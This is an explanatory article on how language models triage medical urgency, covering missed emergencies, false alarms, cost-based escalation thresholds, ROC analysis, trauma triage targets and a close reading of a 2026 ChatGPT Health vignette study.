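# Missed Emergencies and Unequal Error Costs When Language Models Support Clinical Decisions

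## Triage, clinical hazards and the two kinds of error

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care and where they should get it. Nurses do it in emergency departments, telephone services do it for callers, and most people do it for themselves when they decide whether a pain can wait. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether to see a doctor, and some clinicians consult them about patients. A model that advises on urgency can make two kinds of error. Under-triage is assigning a lower urgency than the case needs, and over-triage is assigning a higher one.

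Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it the case of a 36-year-old man with asthma who was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The physicians who set the reference answers judged that he should go to an emergency department immediately. In 15 of 16 versions of the case, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

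If he follows that advice and the attack worsens overnight, the delay could kill him. If instead the second puff works and he is breathing easily, sending him to an emergency department would be over-triage. He would lose an evening and perhaps some money, and the staff would have one more patient to see. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise write that under-triage can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly adds to the use of health care. But many unnecessary visits together can also do harm, because they lengthen waits in emergency departments, and Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* that long waits there are associated with higher mortality.

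The asthma case illustrates under-triage but is a poor guide to how often it happens. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five other models. Three mostly picked too low a level of urgency when they had to answer with a single letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words.

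### Scales of urgency

Clinicians call the urgency of a patient's need for care "acuity". Ramaswamy and colleagues graded it on four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same four levels for 914 test cases from five public datasets.

Emergency departments need a different scale because their patients have already arrived. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the one that 94% of US departments use. It has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the triage nurse assigns a level by answering four questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe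 pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, counting all laboratory tests as one kind. More than one kind means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if any value is dangerous.

The second question is whether the man with asthma could easily get worse. A nurse who thinks so assigns level 2 and stops there. Otherwise, the nurse goes on to count a nebuliser treatment and perhaps a chest X-ray, and assigns level 3. In the version of the case that includes measurements, his oxygen saturation is 93 to 94%. The limit for that check is 92%, so the reading would not correct a mistakenly assigned level 3, though his pulse or breathing rate might. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses got this second decision right only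 about 43% of the time.

The two scales have no fixed conversion. One is used to tell a person at home where to go and when, and the other to rank people who have already arrived. Some cases also have no single right level. Emergency physicians rated 667 of the AcuityBench cases, with five physicians to a case, and disagreed too much on 217 of them, almost a third, for Linzmayer and colleagues to name a correct answer. In cases like these, an apparent miss may only be a difference of opinion.

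### Counting the errors

A hazard is a danger in a case that calls for action, such as an emergency, a drug interaction or a suicide risk. Escalation means sending the case to more urgent care or to a human clinician. Once someone has decided which cases contain a hazard, every decision about whether to escalate falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for an invented group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a hazard.

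| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System escalates | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| System does not escalate | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true hazards that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The other 20% are misses. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The other 10% are false alarms. A more cautious system would flag more patients, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. How many extra false alarms to accept for each miss avoided should depend on how much harm each error does.

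Both of those figures start from the patient's true condition. A nurse or patient who has only the system's answer needs the predictive values, which start from that answer. When this system escalates, it is right 40 times in 135, a positive predictive value of 30%. When it does not, it is right 855 times in 865, a negative predictive value of about 99%. The 99% is less reassuring than it looks because hazards are rare in this group. A system that never escalated anyone would have a negative predictive value of 95%. Although it would miss every hazard, it would also be more accurate overall than the system in the table, at 95% compared with 89.5%.

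The prevalence of a hazard is the share of patients who have it, which is 5% in the table. If prevalence were 50% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise from 30% to 89%. Tests with written cases often have a prevalence near 50%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), 25 of 50 cases needed immediate emergency evaluation, and six models reached an overall accuracy of 89%. Sending every patient to the emergency department would have been 50% accurate on those cases, but only 5% accurate on the patients in the table.

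The under-triage rate also depends on the denominator. The ten missed patients are 1% of all patients the system assessed but 20% of those in danger, and published rates differ in which denominator they use.

### Who can catch a miss

The harm from a missed emergency depends partly on who sees the case next, and when a model advises the public, that is only the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of such advice with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios and chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search. When given the full scenario directly, the models chose the right course in 56.3% of cases on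 average. Participants who consulted them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Participants with and without a model tended to underestimate the urgency.

Two of those participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient given the second answer would have had nobody else to correct it. Bean and colleagues also saw users steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes, so users do sometimes correct such errors themselves.

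There is better protection against a model's errors when it supports a clinician, who has the patient in the room and can act on a danger that the model leaves out. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this arrangement, in which clinical officers had a language model's help in 4,693 patient visits and worked without it in 4,654. The clinician's presence helps only as long as the clinician keeps looking for dangers independently. People can also pass over a correct warning. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone.

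Hospitals can also have a model screen text that no clinician has read yet, such as patient portal messages or whole patient records. AcuityBench contains 60 synthetic portal messages. If staff also read the unflagged messages in turn, they will still see an urgent one that the model missed, though later than they should. But if they open only what the model flags, nobody will catch the miss or learn that it happened.

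### How often people miss emergencies

In the largest study of triage by nurses, Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million adult visits to Kaiser Permanente Northern California's 21 emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. There were too many patients to re-examine, so the researchers inferred the correct triage level from what happened afterwards. They counted a patient at level 3 as under-triaged if the patient later needed a critical intervention. They counted a patient at level 2 or 3 as over-triaged if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource.

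By this measure the nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, with 28.9% over-triaged and 3.3% under-triaged. But few patients need a critical intervention, and among those who did, the nurses gave 65.9% level 1 or 2, with a specificity of 83.4%. They gave the other third middle or lower levels, including some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs. The method is somewhat hard on the nurses because it relies on hindsight, cannot fully allow for patients who deteriorated unexpectedly after triage, and counts many errors that Sax and colleagues think may matter little. The results also cover version 4 of the index, which version 5 has since replaced.

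The rate of missed emergencies varies a great deal by disease. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, followed 5,929 patients of the same hospitals who turned out to have one of three dangerous conditions. Nurses had put 39.2% of those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a type of brain bleed) at level 3, compared with 30.4% of those with an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the main artery) and 16.1% of those with a severe type of heart attack. A model that missed 30% of emergencies in a test would therefore do worse than these nurses if the cases were heart attacks, about the same if they were dissections, and somewhat better if they were brain bleeds. Without a human result on comparable cases, the 30% is very weak evidence of whether the model makes patients safer.

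Under-triage delayed care more for brain bleeds than for heart attacks. Under-triaged patients with a brain bleed waited 2.4 minutes longer for a head scan to be ordered and, if they were given blood-pressure drugs, 33 minutes longer to get them. Under-triage barely delayed the first tests for heart attacks, because nurses at the hospitals arrange a rapid electrocardiogram under a standing protocol. A patient at home who is told by a chatbot to wait a day doesn't have that safeguard.

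The clearest way to compare people and models is to have them assess the same patients. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) did this with about 1,500 patients, using physicians' assessments as the standard. Nurses agreed with the physicians on 53.1% of patients. Against that baseline, ChatGPT 4o would look like an improvement, at 76.1%, and Grok 3 like a step back, at 47.0%.

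Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, argue that consumer tools should be compared with the people who would use them. A nurse is a poor comparison for such tools because few users have one to ask. Their review of 19 studies covered laypeople, language models and symptom checkers, which are older apps and websites that recommend a level of care based on a user's symptoms. On average, across the studies that reported it, symptom checkers recognised 74.5% of emergencies, laypeople 67.9% and language models 66.7%. For complaints that people could safely treat at home, the figures were 42.1%, 35.6% and 10.8%. The models of that period were therefore no better than their users at spotting an emergency, and they sent nearly everyone with a minor complaint to a doctor. These averages are rough because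 they combine studies with different cases, most of which were invented and clear-cut, and 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect.

Studies that reuse one set of cases allow firmer conclusions. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021) had 91 US adults judge 45 written cases that 15 symptom checkers had already processed for a study published in 2015. Overall accuracy was about equal, at 60.9% for the adults and 58% for the checkers, and the checkers detected 80.6% of the emergencies. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) then tested 22 apps available in 2020 on the same cases. Median accuracy had changed little since 2015, from 59.1% to 55.8%, but the errors had shifted toward under-triage. The earlier checkers made 2.8 over-triage errors for each under-triage error, while the later ones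 made 1.1 and missed more than 40% of emergencies.

The language models in the Kopka review, mainly GPT-3 and GPT-4, are long out of date. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Those rates look far better than a third of emergencies missed, and the models probably have improved. It is harder to say how much better they now are than the people who consult them, because the laypeople in the review judged different cases.

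## How the costs of errors set the threshold for escalation

A system that screens patients can usually, at best, estimate the probability that someone has a medical emergency. Its designers must decide how high that probability has to be before the case goes to more urgent care. They can calculate this threshold from the costs of the two possible errors, missing an emergency and escalating a case unnecessarily.

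### Deriving the threshold

Call the estimated probability of a hazard p, the cost of a miss C_FN (for "false negative") and the cost of a false alarm C_FP (for "false positive"). Leaving a case alone is an error only if there is a hazard, so the expected cost of doing so is p × C_FN. Escalating is an error only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalation is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

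p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalation is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 5 gives about 17%, and a ratio of 100 gives about 1%. Because only the ratio matters, nobody has to put a price on a life to use the rule, but they do have to say how many unnecessary visits they would accept to catch one more emergency.

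If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as escalating needlessly, a cost ratio of 10, the system should escalate a patient who is 90% likely to be fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule for deriving the threshold from the costs of errors in machine learning, and gives a parallel from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which implies a cost ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%.

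Pauker and Kassirer (1980) applied this rule to medicine earlier, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, to decide when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write their threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with B as the cost of a miss and H as the cost of a false alarm.

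On this definition, the cost of a miss is the harm that escalation would have prevented, which can be much less than the harm the disease does. Missing a heart attack therefore does less harm when the patient is in a hospital whose nurses arrange an electrocardiogram anyway than when the patient is at home.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Suppose an emergency visit costs 1 unit and a missed emergency costs 10. A patient with a real emergency also needs the visit, so escalation saves only 9 units, and the threshold is 1/10. Counting the saving as 10 would wrongly give 1/11. The error is small here but grows as the visit costs more.

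### When the probability is wrong

The rule works only if the probabilities are right, and a probability that is right for one group of patients can be wrong for another. Suppose half the cases in a test set are emergencies and a system is well calibrated on that set, so that half the cases it rates at 50% are emergencies. Elkan derives a formula for adjusting such an estimate to a population with a different prevalence, provided that emergencies look the same in both populations and so do non-emergencies. If only 5% of patients in the new population have an emergency, the 50% estimate becomes 5%. At a cost ratio of 10, the rule is to escalate at 50% but not at 5%.

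Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that most of the models they tested on triage cases were poorly calibrated. They propose that clinicians review a sample of local cases, choose a cost ratio, and find the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost on that sample. The cut-off might be 30% on the model's own scale even if the formula gives 9%. This method works as long as the model ranks patients in roughly the right order and the relation between its estimates and real outcomes stays stable. Elkan recommended much the same for an older type of classifier, naive Bayes, which tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

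### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a system's sensitivity (vertical axis) against its false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) as its threshold changes. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the system escalates nobody, to the top right, where it escalates everybody. A good system's curve rises steeply and then flattens out.

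The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the system ranks a random emergency above a random harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, a system with an AUROC of 0.98 can still miss half of all emergencies if its threshold is too high.

Metz (1978), in *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, used the average cost of a decision to find the best point on the curve. Per patient, misses cost prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN, and false alarms cost (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × C_FP. Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile as long as it saves more on misses than it adds in false alarms. The two balance where the slope of the curve equals:

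((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives the example of a slow-growing cancer. Finding it early adds half a year of life, and a false positive takes away 0.05 years because of the risks of surgery, so the benefit is 10 times the harm. If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 0.90, which on the example's curve gives 80% sensitivity and a 17% false-positive rate. If only 1% have it, the threshold should be where the slope is 9.9, which gives 42% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate.

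The best policy in the second population therefore misses more than half of the cancers, even though a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The probability threshold is 1/11 in both populations, but when the disease is rare, a result has to be much more abnormal to raise the probability that high.

### Comparing two systems

A hospital choosing between two finished products can compare only their operating points. The table shows the total costs of using two such systems on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a hazard, in units of one false alarm.

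| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 28% |
| Hazards missed | 26 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 266 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 121 | 268.5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 225 | 278.5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 355 | 291 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 615 | 316 |

The rates for system A are those that Yamin and colleagues report for ChatGPT Health on the clear-cut cases in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. System B is invented, but its rates are near the worse end of the range for the other models in the comparison. By default, those models caught 94 to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%.

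System B misses 23.5 fewer hazards but raises 171 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm (171 ÷ 23.5). Net benefit, a score that subtracts weighted false alarms from the hazards caught, would rank the two systems the same way.

A is the best option only when a miss costs between about 4 and 7.3 times as much as a false alarm. Below that range, escalating nobody costs less than using A. B is the best option from 7.3 up to a ratio of about 274, above which escalating everyone costs less.

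The break-even point also rises as hazards become rarer. If 10 of the 1,000 patients have a hazard instead of 50, B catches only 4.7 more hazards than A and raises 178 more false alarms, so B is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 38 times as harmful as a false alarm. In the test set used to produce A's figures, 11% of cases were emergencies, and the break-even point is about 3. A cautious system therefore looks better in a test with many emergencies than it would among ordinary users, who rarely have one.

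### More than two levels of urgency

A single threshold is not enough for a scale with four or five levels. Elkan's general rule uses a cost matrix, which lists the cost of each answer for each true state. The system multiplies each cost by the probability of that state, adds the results for each answer, and chooses the answer with the lowest total. The matrix below is invented and has only three levels. One unit is the cost of an unnecessary doctor's appointment.

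| Advice | Patient needs home care | Patient needs a doctor within 48 hours | Patient needs emergency care now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| See a doctor within 48 hours | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Go to the emergency department | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A patient might have a 30% chance of needing home care, a 60% chance of needing a doctor and a 10% chance of needing emergency care. Advice to see a doctor then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.3. Advice to go to the emergency department has an expected cost of 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 2, or 2.1, and advice to stay at home has one of 6.4. The emergency department is therefore the best advice, although the patient most probably needs a doctor's appointment. If the chance of an emergency were 8% and the chance of needing a doctor 62%, advice to see a doctor would be better, with an expected cost of 1.9 against 2.1 for the emergency department.

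The result depends heavily on the cost of 20 that the matrix assigns to telling a patient with a true emergency to see a doctor within 48 hours. That cost might be much lower for an infection that worsens slowly. For the man with asthma, it could be almost as high as the cost of telling him to stay at home, so an answer in the middle of the scale is not always a safe compromise.

Another middle option is to find out more first. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. In an example from the National Academies, the probability of heart disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, so a doctor who would treat at 76% has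 no reason to order the test. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's follow-up questions. Asking the man with asthma whether he can speak in full sentences is useful if the chatbot would send him to hospital after one answer but not the other.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can waste the patient's time and money and lead to needless blood tests or scans, which may lead to further tests. It also burdens staff and other patients. A study of triage in Brazil, *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, points out that a patient's triage level often determines where in the department the patient goes, and that it influences how many resources physicians use. The study suggests that the indirect effects of over-triage may be as harmful as under-triage. When a nurse moves ten patients up to level 2, for example, everyone already at that level must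 compete with ten more people.

A false alarm in trauma care can take six doctors away from other patients. Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, studied a hospital in Fresno, California, where a full trauma alert summons six doctors, including a senior trauma surgeon. If the ambulance gives no warning, they have 15 minutes to arrive.

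The most serious way false alarms could lead to missed hazards is by crowding emergency departments. In *Emergency department overcrowding*, a position statement by Canadian emergency physicians, Li, McLeod and colleagues (2026) cite a large UK analysis that found one additional death for every 72 patients who waited more than 8 to 12 hours for a hospital bed. They also write that triage assessments are brief and imperfect, so a longer queue raises the risk that someone in it deteriorates unnoticed.

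But the main cause of crowding, according to the same statement, is a shortage of ward beds, which leaves admitted patients waiting in the emergency department. That is a reason not to blame crowding on cautious advice. Patients with minor complaints who need few tests and little nursing have a minimal effect on other patients' waits, and Li and colleagues warn that discouraging visits may be dangerous. An unnecessary referral for a sore throat therefore probably delays other patients very little, while one for vague chest pain delays them more because that patient may occupy a monitored bed for hours.

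The cost of a false alarm also depends on how busy the hospital is. According to Li and colleagues, patient flow deteriorates once about 85% of acute beds are full, and beyond that point a small rise in demand can cause disproportionate delays. The threshold formula treats C_FP as fixed, which is reasonable for one patient on a quiet day. But a widely used chatbot that sent many more people to the same few hospitals would itself raise C_FP.

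When a model flags messages or records for staff to read, false alarms take up their attention. About one in seven of system B's alerts is correct at 5% prevalence, and about one in 30 at 1%. Staff who repeatedly find false alarms may start ignoring alerts. If they ignored half of them at random, B's effective sensitivity would fall from 95% to 47.5%, slightly below system A's, and they would still handle 133 false alarms, compared with 95 for A. The software's sensitivity is therefore only an upper limit on the share of hazards that reach someone who acts on them.

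### Who should set the ratio

The people affected by these errors would not all choose the same cost ratio. A patient with chest pain suffers most of the harm from a miss and almost none from crowding, though an unneeded visit may leave them with a large bill. A clinician may expect blame for a missed heart attack but seldom for an unneeded referral. A hospital has to consider everyone in the waiting room, and a payer has to consider what else the money could buy. Yamin and colleagues conclude that no ratio is universally correct. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones.

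Djulbegovic and colleagues include patients' preferences in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it relative to the harm of the disease. A patient who minds the treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. This suits decisions that mainly affect the patient, such as whether to take a blood thinner. It suits triage less well, because a patient who chooses a very low threshold takes a place in the queue that someone else may need. There is a good case for letting patients adjust the ratio within limits that a hospital or health service sets.

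Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, argue that decision-support software should match the institution's policy on the two errors, even where that policy is implicit. An implicit policy is hard to identify. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have not widely used the threshold model, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. Some of the gap may come from misuse of the model, and some from people not weighing risks as it prescribes. Either way, the ratio clinicians state in a meeting may differ from the one they apply to patients. Even if nobody states a ratio, a language model's advice reflects one, which researchers can estimate from its answers.

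### The tolerances for trauma triage

Ambulance crews have to decide whether an injured person should go to a specialised trauma centre or to an ordinary hospital. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022) give American trauma surgeons' targets for these decisions in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*. At most 5% of seriously injured patients should go to an ordinary hospital (under-triage), and at most 35% of the others should go to a trauma centre. Preventing under-triage takes priority because under-triage leads to deaths. In a study that Newgard and colleagues call a landmark, seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had 25% lower mortality after a year.

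The figures come from the American College of Surgeons and are based on expert consensus. According to Davis and colleagues, the 2006 edition of the College's standards accepted 25 to 50% over-triage to keep under-triage below 5%, and the 2014 edition narrowed the over-triage range to 25 to 35%. They found no study that had validated either range.

The two targets also do not specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 10% of injured patients are seriously injured, a system that exactly meets both targets is better than sending nobody to a trauma centre when a miss is more than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than sending everybody when a miss is less than 117 times as bad. A surgeon who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad and one who thinks it is 100 times as bad could therefore both accept the targets.

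In practice, trauma systems come closer to the over-triage target. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found 12 to 31% over-triage and 14 to 34% under-triage. Older patients show how hard it can be to meet both targets at once. In one study from the review *Evaluation of elderly specific pre-hospital trauma triage criteria*, the standard adult criteria had a sensitivity of 39.9% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Adding vital-sign limits suited to older people, then other illnesses, then the use of blood thinners raised sensitivity to 95.6%, but the false-alarm rate reached 86%. Trauma centres may also lack room for the additional patients identified by better triage. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that centres in Pennsylvania would need five times their capacity to meet the 5% target.

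Hospitals can also report very different error rates from the same records. The College's 2014 standards introduced a method for checking whether a hospital called out its full trauma team for the right patients. It calculates under-triage by dividing the missed patients by all patients who did not get the full team, and over-triage by dividing the false alarms by all who did. In Fresno this gave 24% under-triage and 45% over-triage. The same counts give 55% and 18% if the missed patients are divided by all seriously injured patients and the false alarms by all less injured patients.

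The severity score behind those counts is a poor guide to who benefits from a full alert. About 4% of the patients the method classed as under-triaged died, compared with 32% of the seriously injured patients who got the full team. Of the 848 patients classed as over-triaged, 112 died. Most of those 112 had arrived close to death or already dead, and doctors never completed the diagnoses the score depends on.

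Trauma triage in England has moved towards fewer false alarms. *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* reports that economic evaluations favour specificity and have consistently found that triage at the American level of sensitivity is not cost-effective. A review of trauma triage tools, *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, found that none explicitly defined its intended trade-off. It also reports that the London Ambulance Service and others revised their tools during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and kept the revised versions afterwards. In 2026 *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* identified four tools with different balances of sensitivity and specificity. It concluded that the choice among them depends on how common major trauma is and on the relative value of the two errors, though earlier economic evaluations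 would favour the most specific tool.

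## Missed emergencies in tests with written cases

Researchers usually use vignettes to measure how often language models miss emergencies. Vignettes are short written patient cases for which physicians have already decided the correct level of urgency. In a test that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in February 2026, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That widely reported figure comes from very few cases, and tests of other systems have found much lower rates.

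### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 medical fields, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. Five team members collected the resulting 960 responses through the ordinary website between 9 and 11 January 2026, starting a new conversation each time.

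Every message used the same template, which asked for a short explanation, one of four letters for the level of urgency, and a confidence rating from 0 to 100%. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, and had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked questions first. The confidence ratings were useless for spotting wrong answers. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and did not predict which answers to the same vignette were wrong.

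To set the correct answers, one researcher gathered guidelines from 56 professional societies, and three physicians on the team independently assigned each case a level. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). But physicians who work from the same guidelines should agree more than physicians who rely on their own judgement, so the figure is weak evidence of whether other doctors would have chosen the same levels. The physicians who rated the AcuityBench cases, for example, often disagreed.

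Half of the vignettes had a single correct urgency level. On these, ChatGPT Health was right in 318 of 480 responses, or 66%. Of its 162 errors, 119 were too cautious and 43 were not cautious enough. It did best in the middle of the scale, with 93% of answers correct for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours.

The article's abstract gives figures of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. These are the shares of cases that ChatGPT Health got right, but some reports presented them as error rates. Pulse Today, a British publication for health professionals, reported the 35% correctly. The mistake makes little difference for emergencies, where the error rate was 52%, but it nearly halves the error rate for non-urgent cases, from 65% to 35%.

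That 65% comes from only four scenarios in which the patient could safely stay at home: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of these cases without measurements and 34% of those with them. It usually erred by recommending an unnecessary doctor's appointment, which costs much less than an unnecessary emergency visit. Advising someone to have unexplained bleeding checked is also not a serious error.

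### What the 52% rests on

The emergency rate comes from 64 responses to four vignettes, each tested under 16 conditions, as the study's supplement confirms. The vignettes are two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when someone with diabetes lacks insulin. The table shows how many responses under-triaged each emergency, including four textbook emergencies that the team tested later.

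| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

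The 64 responses are not independent, because the 16 versions of a vignette describe the same illness and mostly got the same answer. A reviewer raised this in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with the article, objecting that a model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations do not affect its output. Treating the responses as 64 unrelated patients gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 63% around the 52% miss rate. Treating the four vignettes as the sample gives miss rates of 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%, and a standard confidence interval for their average covers the whole range from 0 to 100%. The 52% is therefore a sound record of what ChatGPT Health did with two illnesses in January 2026, but it is almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

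The miss rate also depends heavily on which illnesses are tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues added the textbook emergencies on 27 January, after the same reviewer questioned the small number of emergency cases. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Pooling the six illnesses gives a miss rate of 17%. If the original test had used the stroke instead of the asthma attack, the rate would have been 8%. The later responses may have come from a different version of the product, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

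Nobody knows which emergencies people bring to the product, so neither 8% nor 17% is a good estimate of the danger to users. Another reviewer argued that people with a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. If so, those who do ask may have emergencies that are not obvious, and the asthma case would represent them better than the stroke case. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the product is free, available at all hours and open to people with urgent symptoms, so some users will have emergencies.

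### Borderline cases and the disputed asthma label

The other half of the vignettes had two acceptable answers. In 12 of these 15 borderline vignettes, the patient could either go to the emergency department or see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These 12 included suspected appendicitis, a suspected clot in a leg vein, and a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. Of ChatGPT Health's 384 responses to these 12 vignettes, 99.5% were acceptable.

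Ramaswamy and colleagues left these cases out of the emergency rate because either answer counted as correct. That is reasonable, but it makes the rate depend heavily on which cases the physicians judged borderline. Under their labels, a patient with suspected appendicitis may wait a day to see a doctor, but not the man with asthma. If they had judged the asthma attack borderline too, the under-triage rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

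The case for sending him to hospital is strongest in the version with measurements. He could breathe out at only about 60% of his personal best speed, his oxygen was low, and the carbon dioxide in his blood was slightly raised. Fast breathing during an asthma attack should lower carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that he was tiring. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret the combination as impending respiratory failure. However, he could still speak in full sentences, and four uses of his inhaler had brought partial relief. A physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think emergency care was the only defensible advice.

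### Relatives' remarks

The abstract of the ChatGPT Health study reports that remarks by friends or relatives playing down the symptoms changed the advice in borderline cases, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The advice differed from ChatGPT Health's baseline answer to the same case in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark (3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13%). The odds ratio calculated directly from those counts is about 4.5. The published ratio comes from a statistical model that compares answers within each case, which tends to give a larger ratio. Its confidence interval is 3.7 to 36.6.

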